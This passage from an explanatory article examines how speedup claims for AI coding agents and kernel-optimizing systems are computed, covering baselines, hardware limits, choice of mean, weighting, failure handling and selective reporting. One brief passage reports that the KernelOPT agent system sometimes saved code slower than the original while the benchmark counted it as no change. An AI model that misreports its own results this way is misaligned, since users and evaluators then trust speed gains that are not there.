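The last column is roughly the third divided by the second. It isn't exact at Level 3, where the researchers have timings against ordinary PyTorch for only 39 of the 50 problems. At Level 2 the agents' code is 79% faster than ordinary PyTorch but only 15% faster than the compiled version. At Level 3 it is 56% faster than ordinary PyTorch and 7% faster than the compiled version. Both comparisons are correct, but a developer who already compiles their models should expect a gain closer to the one over compiled PyTorch.

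Differences in precision also affect KernelOPT's figures. Of the 70 programs that its agents improved, at least 16 multiply matrices in TF32 or a 16-bit format, and one more may do so depending on the user's software settings. When Poddar and colleagues recalculated the averages as if those 17 programs had gained nothing, the speedups over compiled PyTorch fell to 1.14×, 1.07× and 1.04×. This probably understates the gains, since some of the 17 would still be faster at equal precision, but nobody has timed them that way. Poddar and colleagues compiled their baseline without matching its arithmetic to that of the new programs, whereas Zhang and colleagues allowed the faster arithmetic in an uncompiled baseline. A compiled baseline with the faster arithmetic would be harder for the models to beat than either of these.

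Expert code is usually even harder to beat. *EdgeKernelBench* (2026) compares programs that language models wrote in one attempt with two engines that companies use in real products, Alibaba's MNN 3.3.0 and NVIDIA's TensorRT 10.3.0. In the best results on the simplest tasks, the models' programs were faster than MNN's on 50.7% of tasks on the CPU and 31.6% on the GPU. On the hardest tasks, the best result was 5.3%, and none of the programs beat TensorRT. These comparisons cover only the tasks that each engine supports, and a new operation may have no expert baseline.

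Ratios against expert code, such as the 0.96× for later tokens in RealisticTritonBench, can't be compared directly with ratios against ordinary PyTorch. A kernel that scores 1.5× against ordinary PyTorch isn't necessarily better than one that scores 0.96× against expert code.

### The hardware's theoretical limit

All software baselines age. The capabilities of a given chip don't, so some benchmarks use the chip itself as the reference point. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, calculate the shortest time in which NVIDIA's B200 GPU could complete each of 235 problems. A kernel can't finish before the chip has done all the arithmetic, and it can't finish before the chip has moved all the data. If the two overlap perfectly,

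shortest time = the larger of (operations ÷ peak arithmetic rate) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

One of the problems, taken from a language model called Jamba, involves moving about 126 megabytes, which takes about 0.016 milliseconds at the chip's 8 terabytes per second. The arithmetic takes at least 0.06 milliseconds, so the problem can't be solved in less time than that.

Lin and colleagues then had AI agents optimise the PyTorch code for every problem, and compared the speedup over PyTorch with the remaining distance from the hardware limit. The two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.10, where 1 would be a perfect relationship and 0 none. A kernel could be 10× as fast as PyTorch and still take more than ten times as long as the hardware required. The original code would then have taken more than a hundred times as long as the hardware required, so the speedup would reflect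 a slow baseline more than a fast kernel.

To combine the two kinds of reference, they define a score that uses the kernel's time T, a baseline's time B and the limit L:

score = 1 / (1 + (T − L) / (B − L))

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. Suppose the baseline takes 100 microseconds and a new kernel takes 75, a speedup of 1.33×. The new kernel scores 0.67 if the limit is 50 microseconds, but only 0.58 if the limit is 10, because a larger share of the possible improvement remains.

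The score still depends on software because B, the baseline, is software. Lin and colleagues plan to use their agents' best solutions as the baseline, which they have not published and expect to replace as better ones appear. A kernel's score could therefore drop between releases even if the kernel doesn't change, which is the problem the hardware limit was supposed to solve. The plain ratio T/L doesn't have this drawback.

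The limit is also an estimate. The calculation uses the size and shape of the data but not the values, so it can miss shortcuts that depend on the values, such as skipping repeated data. A kernel that uses such a shortcut might appear to beat the limit. The chip may also slow down to save power or avoid overheating, and then no kernel can reach the limit.

Gao and colleagues apply the same idea to Huawei's Ascend 910B2 chip, with a separate limit for each of 1,060 test cases. They also keep a software baseline so that the score still relates to something users can run. Their final score is a weighted composite, with 20% for code that compiles, 30% for correct answers and 50% for speed. Matching the baseline earns half the speed points. A correct kernel that is as fast as the existing software therefore gets 75 points out of 100, which a reader could easily mistake for 75% of what the chip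 can do.

### The case for a simple baseline

It is sometimes reasonable to test against a baseline that isn't the strongest available. Ordinary PyTorch code exists for nearly every problem, is readable, and runs on many kinds of hardware. For those reasons, Lin and colleagues include it in their benchmark to define what the kernel should compute, but they warn against treating it as a strong competitor.

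Zhang and colleagues wanted a more realistic baseline, but they chose ordinary PyTorch over the compiled version. The compiler fails on some programs, including kinds of code that appear in KernelBench's Level 3. Earlier KernelBench results also used ordinary PyTorch, so by keeping it, Zhang and colleagues could show how much of those results came from TF32. Testing whether a model can beat plain code is also different from testing it against a compiler.

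Their choice of a simple baseline also did not weaken their conclusion. They found that no model was faster than PyTorch on average at 32-bit precision, and a stronger baseline would only have made the models look slower. But when the aim is to show that a new system is much faster, a simple baseline makes the claim easier to support.

Reporting a second baseline takes little extra work once the tests are running. *DataKernelBench* (2026), which has language models write GPU code for database queries, measures every speedup against compiled PyTorch and also gives the times for ordinary PyTorch, to show how strong the compiled version is. It also reports times for two database engines, DuckDB and Sirius. People who run database queries probably care most about the engine times, since they would be unlikely to write their queries in PyTorch.

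## Which average was used, and which results went into it

The invented engine's 121% came from an arithmetic mean. Two other kinds of average are in common use, and both give a lower figure for the same four ratios. With ratios r₁ to rₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ that sum to 1, the three are

arithmetic mean = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

geometric mean = r₁^w₁ × r₂^w₂ × … × rₙ^wₙ

harmonic mean = 1 / (w₁/r₁ + w₂/r₂ + … + wₙ/rₙ)

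The engine's ratios are 4.00, 1.10, 1.00 and 0.80, so with the team's weights the harmonic mean is

1 / (0.4/4.00 + 0.3/1.10 + 0.2/1.00 + 0.1/0.80) = 1.43

and the headline would be "43% faster".

| Weights | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The team's (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | 121% | 75% | 43% |
| Equal (0.25 each) | 73% | 37% | 17% |

In every row, as for any set of positive ratios, the arithmetic mean is at least as high as the geometric mean, which is at least as high as the harmonic mean. The three are equal only when all the ratios are equal, and they move apart as the ratios spread out. *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* (Smith, 1988) gives an example in which one program runs at a fixed speed of 1 and a second program's speed varies. The three means are close together while the second speed is between 1 and 2, but when it reaches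 1,000, the arithmetic mean is 500.5, the geometric mean is 31.6 and the harmonic mean is 2.0.

Readers often can't tell which mean was used. According to Nematallah, most of the work presented at MICRO 2023, a leading conference on processor design, did not state how it averaged its results.

### Why the arithmetic mean runs high

Suppose computer A takes 10 seconds on each of two tests, and computer B takes 5 seconds on the first and 20 on the second. B's speedups over A are 2 and 0.5. Their arithmetic mean is 1.25, so B appears 25% faster than A. If B is the baseline instead, A's speedups are 0.5 and 2. Their mean is also 1.25, so A appears 25% faster than B.

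This happens because doubling a speed adds 1 to the ratio while halving it subtracts only 0.5, so a gain outweighs a loss of the same proportion.

The total times show which computer is faster on this work. A needs 20 seconds and B needs 25, so B's total speedup is 0.8. The harmonic mean of B's two speedups is also 0.8. But the harmonic mean has the opposite bias. With B as the baseline, it also gives A a score of 0.8, which would make each computer 20% slower than the other. The harmonic mean matched B's total speedup only because A, the baseline in that comparison, spent equal time on the two tests.

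John shows in *More on finding a Single Number to indicate Overall Performance* that the unweighted harmonic mean of speedups equals the total speedup when every program takes the same time on the old system, and that the unweighted arithmetic mean equals it when every program takes the same time on the new one. John's examples use five programs with speedups of 2, 1, 4, 0.8 and 1.25, and vary only how long the programs run.

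| Running times | Total, old system | Total, new system | Total speedup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal on the new system | 905 s | 500 s | 1.81× |
| Equal on the old system | 500 s | 380 s | 1.32× |
| Equal on neither | 2,000 s | 1,800 s | 1.11× |

The arithmetic mean of the five speedups is 1.81, the geometric mean 1.52 and the harmonic mean 1.32. All three are too high for the last row, where the program that got slower had taken half of the old total running time. A harmonic mean weighted by each program's share of the old running time gives the correct figure for that row, 1.11, and so does an arithmetic mean weighted by shares of the new running time.

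Under John's conditions, the unweighted arithmetic mean assumes that the user runs every program for an equal part of the day on the new system. A program that is now 4× as fast therefore does four times as much work as before, and the mix of work shifts towards whatever the new system does best. Some users do work this way, as in John's example of a computer that simulates digital circuits for half of each day and runs chemistry programs for the other half, however much work it completes. For a fixed list of jobs, though, the unweighted arithmetic mean usually overstates the speedup.

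### A mean that doesn't depend on the baseline

In *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (1986), Philip Fleming and John Wallace argued that the geometric mean is the only correct way to average results that have been divided by a baseline. One of their tables, which Smith reprints, gives the running times of two programs on three processors, in unspecified units.

| Processor | First program (weight 0.6) | Second program (weight 0.4) |
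| --- | --- | --- |
| X | 20 | 40 |
| Y | 10 | 80 |
| Z | 40 | 20 |

With these times, the weighted arithmetic mean of the speedups depends heavily on which processor is the baseline.

| Baseline | Score of X | Score of Y | Score of Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.10 |
| Y | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| Z | 1.40 | 2.50 | 1.00 |

The processor used as the baseline comes last every time. From the same four measurements, Y's maker could advertise a chip 2.5× as fast as Z, and Z's maker could advertise one 1.75× as fast as Y. The geometric mean removes this contradiction because it gives the same ratios whichever processor is the baseline. Y is 1.15× as fast as X, and X is 1.15× as fast as Z, so Y is 1.32× as fast as Z.

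Fleming and Wallace proved that no other average can do this if it meets three requirements:

- If all the results are the same number, the average is that number.
- The order of the results makes no difference.
- Multiplying two lists of results entry by entry and then averaging gives the same answer as averaging each list and multiplying the two averages.

The third requirement deals with baselines. Changing the baseline multiplies each program's speedup by a factor that is the same for every system tested. If the average meets this requirement, every system's score changes by the same proportion, so the systems' relative scores stay the same.

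The proof is short. Take three results a, b and c, and write M(a, b, c) for their average. By the second requirement, M(a, b, c), M(b, c, a) and M(c, a, b) are equal, so their product is M(a, b, c) cubed. By the third, that product is also M(abc, bca, cab). Those three entries are the same number, so by the first requirement their average is abc. M(a, b, c) is therefore the cube root of abc, which is the geometric mean. The same steps work for any number of results. (They cover equal weights, but raising each result to the power of its weight keeps the third property.)

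So the geometric mean is the only consistent choice, but the proof does not establish whether a consistent score predicts how long someone's work will take.

### The case for total time

Smith replied two years later. He took the time needed for a specified amount of computation as the ultimate measure of performance. In his example, two programs each perform 100 million floating-point operations on each of three computers. The table shows means of each computer's two speeds, in millions of operations per second.

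| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program 1 | 1 s | 10 s | 20 s |
| Program 2 | 1,000 s | 100 s | 20 s |
| Total time | 1,001 s | 110 s | 40 s |
| Arithmetic mean | 50.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

The geometric mean gives computers 1 and 2 the same score, although one takes 1,001 seconds and the other 110. The arithmetic mean is worse, because it makes computer 1 look ten times as fast as computer 3 when it actually takes 25 times as long. Only the harmonic mean is consistent with the total times. When the programs do equal amounts of work, the harmonic mean of their speeds is the total number of operations divided by the total time.

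*Choosing the Right Mean*, a textbook supplement that uses the same running times, shows that the two computers would take the same total time only if a user ran the first program 100 times for every run of the second. Each computer would then need 1,100 seconds for those 101 runs. With three or more computers, generally no mix of programs matches all the geometric means at once.

Smith also used Fleming and Wallace's own table to argue against the geometric mean. With their weights, the average running time is 28 on X, 32 on Z and 38 on Y, so the geometric mean ranks the slowest machine first. He accepted that the geometric mean is consistent but called it "consistently wrong". To solve the baseline problem, he proposed adding up the times before dividing by the baseline. Like the geometric mean, a ratio of totals doesn't reverse the ranking when the baseline changes. Y takes 1.36 times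 as long as X whichever of them is the baseline. This doesn't contradict the proof, because a ratio of totals isn't an average of ratios.

As Smith points out, Fleming and Wallace also thought that averaging the raw times was right when the times themselves mattered, and had used this same table to show it. The remaining disagreement is about how to summarise a set of programs that nobody runs as a single job.

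### Seconds saved or percentages gained

Total time also has a weakness. It weights each program by its running time, which is often arbitrary in a benchmark suite. Nematallah gives the example of two programs from SPEC's 2017 suite that took 503 and 113 seconds on the same server. A 10% improvement to the first reduces the total by about 4.5 times as much as a 10% improvement to the second, although nobody thinks the first program is 4.5 times as important.

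Lieven Eeckhout's *R.I.P. Geomean Speedup* (2024) argues against the geometric mean, as Smith did, and proposes harmonic means that treat every program as doing equal work or taking equal time. This removes the effect of the programs' accidental lengths. Nematallah objects that a harmonic mean still assumes the programs run one after another, so that a second saved on any of them is worth the same, which isn't true of a suite of unrelated programs.

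Nematallah's own rule for choosing an average depends first on whether relative or absolute changes matter in the quantity the user cares about, such as waiting time. If relative changes matter, so that a 10% reduction is equally welcome in any program, the geometric mean is correct. If absolute changes matter, the arithmetic mean is correct when the measured number is directly proportional to that quantity, and the harmonic mean is correct when it is inversely proportional. In both cases, the weights convert the measured number into the quantity. For a speedup claim about a fixed job, the new running time is inversely proportional to the speedup, so the rule gives a harmonic mean weighted by the old running times, which is the total-speedup formula.

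The choice of average can affect which machine a buyer picks. Nematallah compared the arithmetic and harmonic means of SPEC throughput results for more than 9,000 machines. Machines with a higher arithmetic mean mostly had a higher harmonic mean too, but one NEC server's harmonic mean was 19% higher than a Supermicro server's, even though its arithmetic mean was slightly lower.

The article starts from what the reader wants to know, which is better than looking for one correct mean, though its aim of settling the question "once and for all" seems optimistic. Its case for the geometric mean is strongest when the reader has no particular workload in mind. Treating equal percentages as equally valuable is a judgement about importance, and it is a poor one for somebody who runs one program all day and another once a month, who should weight the programs by running time instead.

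The invented engine's results can't be totaled, because milliseconds can't be added to gigabytes. The geometric mean is probably the most defensible of the three, and it lowers the headline figure from 121% to 75%.

### What one extreme result does

Suppose a system has no effect on nine tasks out of ten. The averages then depend entirely on the tenth.

| Tenth speedup | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
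| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100× | 10.90 | 1.58 | 1.11 |
| 10× | 1.90 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| 0.1× | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| 0.01× | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.09 |

With ten results, one very large speedup can raise the arithmetic mean without limit, but one severe slowdown can't lower it by more than 10%. The harmonic mean is more sensitive to slowdowns. Nematallah notes that a single result can't raise it by more than about 11%, but a single very slow result can pull it close to zero. In the geometric mean, a tenfold gain and a tenfold loss cancel out.

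Even a harmonic mean can hide a slowdown when there are few results. Liu and colleagues give the example of two inputs with speedups of 0.75 and 1,000, which have a harmonic mean of about 1.50. A user who mostly has the first kind of input would expect the program to be 50% faster, but it would usually take a third longer. Milder cases are common. In an earlier set of runs on Accelerate Bench, their benchmark for coding agents, 342 correct programs with detailed timings were faster overall, but 102 of them were slower than the original on at least one input, 28 of those by more than 5%.

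KernelOPT, the system of agents that rewrites GPU kernels, achieved its largest speedup, 88.63×, on a problem that multiplies a matrix by a diagonal one. Since a diagonal matrix only scales the rows of the other, most of the original arithmetic was unnecessary. Three more of the 100 single-operation problems had speedups above 10×. Poddar and colleagues report a geometric mean of 1.40× for all 100 problems and 1.245× without those four. The median is 1.01×, so a typical problem ran almost no faster.

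Those published figures put limits on the other two means. The harmonic mean of the same 100 results can't exceed 1.3×, while the arithmetic mean must be above 2.5×, and a less careful team could have advertised the arithmetic mean.

### Why Accelerate Bench has two leaders

On Accelerate Bench, Claude Sonnet 5.5 saves more running time on average than Claude Opus 5.5 (67.4% versus 59.4%), but Opus has the higher geometric mean speedup (3.94× versus 3.83×).

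The reason is that the main score, time saved, is a harmonic mean in another form. An agent has eight hours to work on a program that originally takes time B, and then submits a version that takes time T. If that version is correct and faster, its reward is 1 − T/B. T/B is the reciprocal of the speedup, so averaging the rewards amounts to averaging reciprocals. Liu and colleagues show that

average reward = 1 − 1/(harmonic mean speedup)

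with failures and slowdowns counted as 1×. Sonnet's 67.4% corresponds to a harmonic mean of 3.07×, and Opus's 59.4% to 2.46×. The two rankings therefore differ in how much credit they give to very large speedups. Going from 10× to 100× raises a task's reward only from 0.90 to 0.99, but in a geometric mean it counts as much as going from 1× to 10×.

The choice of average can change which agent ranks higher. Suppose one agent doubles the speed of two programs, while another leaves the first program unchanged and makes the second 9× as fast. The first agent saves more running time on average (50% versus 44%), but the second has the higher geometric mean speedup (3× versus 2×).

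The two Claude agents differ in a similar way. Sonnet made all 32 programs at least 1.25× as fast. Opus did so for only 27, but it reached 10× on five tasks, compared with four for Sonnet.

On three of the five tasks where Opus fell short, the provider's safety classifiers had stopped the runs after flagging their content as related to cybersecurity or biology, and the benchmark counted them as failures. Opus saved 65.6% on its other 29 tasks. In ordinary use, the coding tool would have switched to an older Claude model, but the test setup prevented this. When Liu and colleagues substituted Sonnet's results on the three tasks, Opus's score rose to 65.2%, which closes most of the gap. Counting the stopped runs as failures is reasonable for someone whose setup has the same restriction, but it understates the model's performance for everyone else.

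Sonnet's eight-point lead is also uncertain. Each agent ran once per task, and when the researchers resampled the tasks, the 95% interval for the lead was 0.0 to 17.3 points.

In an earlier version of the benchmark, the two measures also ranked other agents differently. GPT-6 Astra led on time saved, with 40.3% against 36.5% for Hy4-Preview, while Hy4-Preview led narrowly on the geometric mean, with 2.13× against 2.11×. Liu and colleagues tried seven scoring rules on those results. GPT-6 Astra came first under all of them except the logarithm of the speedup, which ranks agents in the same order as the geometric mean. Two tasks with very large gains supplied 22.1% of all the credit under time saved and 38.4% under the logarithm.

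Both rankings are valid. Ranking by time saved suits someone who expects to run a varied set of programs and wants each to finish sooner. The geometric mean is more useful to someone who wants to know how often an agent finds a dramatic improvement, though a count of the tasks above 10× would measure that more directly.

### Averaging only the successes

A team can raise any of the three means by leaving out results. Poddar and colleagues report geometric mean speedups over compiled PyTorch both for all problems and for only those that KernelOPT made more than 1.03× as fast.

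| KernelBench level | Problems improved | All problems | Improved problems only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (single operations) | 36 of 100 | 1.40× | 2.54× |
| 2 (chains of operations) | 23 of 100 | 1.15× | 1.84× |
| 3 (complete models) | 11 of 50 | 1.07× | 1.37× |

The right-hand column shows only how large the gain is when there is one. A developer deciding whether to try the system on a new model doesn't yet know whether that model will be like the 11 or the 39.

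If the omitted results are all close to 1×, a reader can estimate the geometric mean for all problems by raising the selected mean to the power of the share of problems selected. At Level 1 this gives 2.54^0.36, or 1.40, and the formula also reproduces the other two rows. A claim of "2.5× on the problems we improved" is therefore of little use without that share.

Selecting which results to average can also show a gain where there is none. If a team averages only results above 1.03×, the average will be above 1.03× even when every difference comes from measurement error. Replacing slowdowns with 1× has a similar but weaker effect. Liu and colleagues submitted the 32 original programs to their benchmark unchanged and measured speedups from 0.923× to 1.017×, with a median just under 1×. Because the benchmark gives slowdowns a reward of zero rather than a negative one, negative errors could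 not offset the small positive ones, and the unchanged programs scored 0.40%. That is negligible beside 67.4%, but it would matter for a claim of a 1% improvement.

Reporting only the best of several attempts is harder to spot. On the earlier version of Accelerate Bench, Hy4-Preview ran the full set of tasks three times and saved 34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2% of the running time, a mean of 35.8%. If its developers had reported only the best round, it would have appeared to match GPT-6 Astra, which scored 40.3% in a single round. Choosing the best attempt separately for each task would have raised the figure further. Liu and colleagues used the median attempt for each task, which avoids most of this problem.

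Best-of-several results aren't always misleading. KernelBench-Verified also averaged the fastest correct kernel from five attempts, and a developer who can make five attempts and test each one will get that result. The figure should come with the number of attempts, and a rival system should get as many.

### What a failure counts as

Suppose an agent makes five programs 4× as fast and breaks five others.

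| Treatment of the five failures | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave them out | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Count each as 1× | 2.50 | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| Count each as 0× | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |

"We counted failures as zero" can refer to two different rows. In Accelerate Bench a failure earns zero time saved, which is the same as a speedup of 1×. A speedup of zero would mean that the job never finishes, and one such result reduces a geometric or harmonic mean to nothing. Benchmarks that use those means therefore need some floor for failures. (Two other benchmarks for code-optimizing agents, GSO and SWE-fficiency, also use harmonic means.)

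Counting a failure as 1× assumes that somebody notices it and goes back to the original program. KernelOPT is designed to do this, and 85 of its 250 problems ended that way: 73 because the new code was too slow, five because it failed the final check and seven because there was no suitable kernel to work on. But the system sometimes saved the slower code anyway. In one case it saved a version that ran at 0.92× the speed of the compiled original, although the problem went into the average as 1×. Anyone who deployed that file without timing it would have lost speed. Poddar and colleagues list three such files at Level 1.

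The 1× convention also leaves out the compute used to search for speedups. The whole evaluation took about 1,100 GPU hours, including the time spent on problems where nothing improved.

Leaving failures out altogether can change which system looks best. In *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike*, Peng, Hu and colleagues (2026) had four language models repair 339 software faults, then compared the speed of the correct repairs with that of the human developers' repairs.

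| Model | Faults repaired | Cost of running the correct repairs (developers' = 100%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.3% | 98.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 83.2% | 101.7% |
| GPT 5.6 | 82.0% | 97.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81.4% | 97.9% |

The two models that repaired the fewest faults wrote the fastest repairs. This is weak evidence about which model writes faster code in general, because the models were asked to fix the faults, with no instruction to make the code fast, and the repairs differed in speed by only about four percentage points. It does show that an average over correct results can rank GPT 5.6 first and Claude Opus 5 third without showing that Claude repaired 18 more of the 339 faults.

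## How the weights decide the score

Using a different average lowered the invented engine's headline gain from 121% to as little as 43%, and changing the weights can move it much further. The table below changes only the weights. It keeps the arithmetic mean and the same four improvement ratios: 4.00 for time to first token, 1.10 for throughput, 1.00 for time per later token and 0.80 for memory. The weights are listed in the same order.

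| Weights | Score | Headline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 4.00 | 300% faster |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 (the team's) | 2.21 | 121% faster |
| 0.25 each | 1.73 | 73% faster |
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.30 | 30% faster |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.80 | 20% slower |

A weighted average can't be higher than the highest ratio or lower than the lowest, so the top and bottom rows are the limits. No team would publish either, but even if every metric must have a weight of at least 0.1, the headline figure can be anything from 17% to 209%. The weights behind the 30% figure would suit the company that processes documents overnight.

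Moving a weight of d from a metric with ratio a to one with ratio b changes the score by d × (b − a). For this engine, only the weight on time to first token makes much difference. Moving 0.1 from memory to time to first token adds 32 percentage points to the score, while moving 0.1 from later tokens to throughput adds one.

### When the weights are hidden

If a team publishes a composite of 2.21 without its weights or ratios, readers can conclude only that at least one metric improved by 2.21× or more, because none of the three means can exceed the largest ratio. The other metrics could have improved, stayed the same or worsened. For example, ratios of 4.32 and 0.10, weighted equally, have an arithmetic mean of 2.21, even though the second metric is ten times worse than before.

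If the team publishes the four ratios but not the weights, a reader can still estimate the most important weight, the one on time to first token. The three smaller ratios lie between 0.80 and 1.10, so their weighted average does too. For the arithmetic mean to reach 2.21, time to first token must have between 38% and 44% of the weight. The reader can decide whether that suits their own use, or ignore the composite and apply their own weights to the ratios.

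### Where weights can come from

Some weights can be measured. If the score is meant to reflect how long a user waits, each part's weight is its share of the old running time, as in the total-speedup formula. The team gave the first token a weight of 0.4 and the later tokens 0.2. On the old engine, the first token takes twice as long as all the later ones combined when there are ten of them, which matches those weights. With 100 later tokens, the first token takes only 17% of the waiting time, so the team's weights reflect waiting time only for very short answers.

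These shares are weights for a harmonic mean, as in the total-speedup formula. For a request with 100 later tokens, an arithmetic mean with the same shares gives a speedup of 1.50 instead of the true 1.14.

A benchmark's mix of cases is easy to mistake for a measured workload. *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests how well language models judge the urgency of medical cases, warns that its pooled accuracy describes the cases in the test, not the patients a deployed system would see. Giving its four levels of urgency equal weight moved some models by up to three places in the ranking, and leaving out one source of cases moved GPT-5-mini from third to eighth.

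The overnight company could also base its comparison on cost, replacing the composite with the price of processing a million tokens. A 10% rise in throughput lowers that price by 9% if the hardware stays the same. But if the old engine ran on a graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory, the new engine needs 50, and a larger card rents for 50% more, the price per token rises by 36%. A fixed weight of 0.1 on memory can't represent the jump in price that occurs when an engine no longer fits on the smaller card.

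Weights can also come from what users say they care about. Waggoner (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking*, proposes deriving them from conjoint analysis, a survey method that shows people hypothetical systems with different combinations of qualities and estimates how much they value each quality. The framework converts those values into weights, multiplies each group's weights by the group's importance, and adds the results. The proposal is theoretical, and no survey has been done for it yet.

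Two of the framework's steps bring back the original problem. It allows several conversion rules, which give different weights. An exponential rule exaggerates strong preferences, and a logistic one flattens them. Somebody also has to decide how important each group is. Suppose chat users weight the engine's metrics 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, and server operators weight them 0.1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3. The engine scores 2.79 for the users and 1.29 for the operators. Counting the groups equally gives 2.04, or "104% faster", which doesn't describe either group's experience well.

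Equal weights are the usual choice when there is no evidence for anything else. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a proposed benchmark for how well people can supervise and update robots and similar systems, sets its 22 weights equal by default and states that none is calibrated. Equal weights have the advantage that nobody has tuned them, but the choice of what to include still matters, as SPECmark89 showed. If memory had been left out, equal weights would have given the engine 103% instead of 73%.

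### Choosing the weights after seeing the results

A team that sets its weights after measuring can favour whichever metric improved most, without reporting any false numbers. The score can then show a gain even when nothing has improved. Suppose the team measures an unchanged engine again and, because of noise, the four ratios come out at 1.03, 0.98, 1.01 and 0.97. Equal weights give a score of 0.998, which is correctly close to no change. Putting 0.7 on the metric with the highest ratio and 0.1 on each of the others gives 1.017, which the team can report as a 1.7% gain.

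People can choose weights that favor their own system without being dishonest. When several sets of weights are defensible, the set that makes the new system look best will tend to seem the most sensible to the people who built it. Andrea Saltelli, a specialist in sensitivity analysis, has argued that composites that haven't undergone such analysis can be "constructed to tell any story" (quoted in *The Sentience Readiness Index*, 2026, which ranks countries by their readiness for the possibility of sentient AI).

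An established method called "benefit of the doubt" scoring deliberately uses flattering weights. Wong, Das and Dhami (2026) use it in *The Token Efficiency Index* to score how economically 39 organisations use AI coding tools, because they lack a principled basis for fixed weights. Their three metrics are how much input the tools reuse from a cache, how often the tools reread what they have cached, and how small a share of tokens goes to expensive models. For each organisation, a program finds the weights that maximise that organisation's score, provided that no organisation would score above 1 with those weights.

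Seven of the 39 organisations got a perfect score, several of them by putting nearly all the weight on a single metric. A high score under this method is therefore weak evidence of all-round efficiency. A low score is much stronger evidence, because it means that no choice of weights would have made the organisation look good beside its peers. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and use a modified version of the method for their headline scores. A team that tunes its own weights without disclosing it also gets a score based on the weights that suit it, but it doesn't choose weights to suit its baseline and rivals in the same way.

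Fixing the weights before the first measurement removes the problem, provided there is a dated record of them.

### Counting one gain twice

Two metrics that measure nearly the same thing give one improvement two shares of the score. Suppose the team reports both the mean and the median time to first token, and both fall to a quarter of their old values. With equal weights on the five metrics, the score is

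(4.00 + 4.00 + 1.10 + 1.00 + 0.80) / 5 = 2.18

and the headline rises from 73% to 118%, although the engine hasn't changed.

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, found this kind of duplication in a widely used ranking of language models, the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. It averages six tests, and two of them, BBH and MMLU-Pro, rank 4,576 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. To estimate how many separate things the six tests measure, Sha and Zhao split the variation among models into independent patterns and calculated

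effective number = 1 / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

where each λ is one pattern's share of the variation. Six equally important patterns would give 6, and a single pattern would give 1. The leaderboard's figure is 1.7.

These tests measure accuracy, but the same check works on speed metrics if there are enough systems to compare. Wong and colleagues checked their three metrics, treating a correlation of 0.7 in either direction as a warning, and the strongest they found was −0.41. A team with one new engine and one baseline can't calculate a meaningful correlation, but it can still ask whether a single code change would be likely to move two of its metrics together. If so, it can drop one or split a single weight between them.

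### Weights built into a formula

A score can have weights that its designers never wrote down as weights. TPCx-AI, a benchmark from the Transaction Processing Performance Council, an industry body, is an established example in machine learning. It runs ten tasks, such as detecting spam and transcribing speech, and reports one figure in "AI use cases per minute":

score = (scale factor × number of use cases × 60) / ⁴√(loading time × training time × serving time × throughput-test time)

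The scale factor is the size of the dataset. The serving test runs the trained models one after another, and the throughput test runs several streams of requests at once.

The fourth root gives the four stage times equal exponents, so halving any one of them raises the score by 19%. In *TPCx-AI under the Microscope* (Tolovski, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2026), training took 71.8% of the benchmark's running time and loading took 0.1%. Halving the training time would shorten the whole run by 36%, and halving the loading time would shorten it by 0.05%, yet either change would raise the score by the same 19%. Equal exponents do keep the longest stage from dominating the score, which is the usual argument for a geometric mean. But the unit is misleading, because a system that scores 19% more "use cases per minute" may not complete noticeably more of them in a minute.

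Tolovski and colleagues mainly criticise the code and data behind the formula. The task that groups customers by their buying habits leaves out a table that the specification lists. Including the table lowered the overall score by 2%, 25%, 28% and 6% at four increasing dataset sizes. They attribute the larger drops at the middle sizes to the task taking up more of the total running time there, so how much each task matters depends on how much data the tester chooses.

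Other corrections raised the score. Replacing the learning algorithm in a task that predicts hard-drive failures made training up to 346× as fast and serving up to 796× as fast, and increased the overall score by up to 87%. All the changes together, including a GPU for three of the tasks and parallel code for another, increased the score by up to 3.8×. A difference between two published scores could therefore come from the benchmark's software as easily as from the machines.

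### One bad task in 498

GSO and SWE-fficiency test whether coding agents can speed up real software. Both compare the agent's code with a reference patch, which is an expert's solution to the same problem. In July 2026, Chen, Sun and colleagues audited both benchmarks in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* They replayed the reference patches on four kinds of cloud machine and recalculated the scores of eight submissions that appear on both public leaderboards. The submissions all use the same agent software, each with a different language model.

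GSO's score is the percentage of its 102 tasks on which an agent succeeds, so each success adds 0.98 points. An agent succeeds on a task if its code is correct and reaches at least 95% of the expert's speedup, the threshold given in *PerfAgent* (2026). An agent that reaches 90% of the expert's speedup gets no points for the task, and one that reaches ten times the expert's speedup gets the same 0.98 points as one that matches it.

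SWE-fficiency has 498 tasks and gives partial credit. For each task it divides the agent's speedup by the expert's, raises any result below 0.001 to that floor, and takes the harmonic mean:

score = 498 / (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r₄₉₈)

A task's influence on the score depends on how much it adds to the sum in the denominator, so tasks can count unequally even though each appears once.

| Agent's speedup ÷ expert's | Added to the denominator |
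| --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 100 |
| 0.001 or less | 1,000 |

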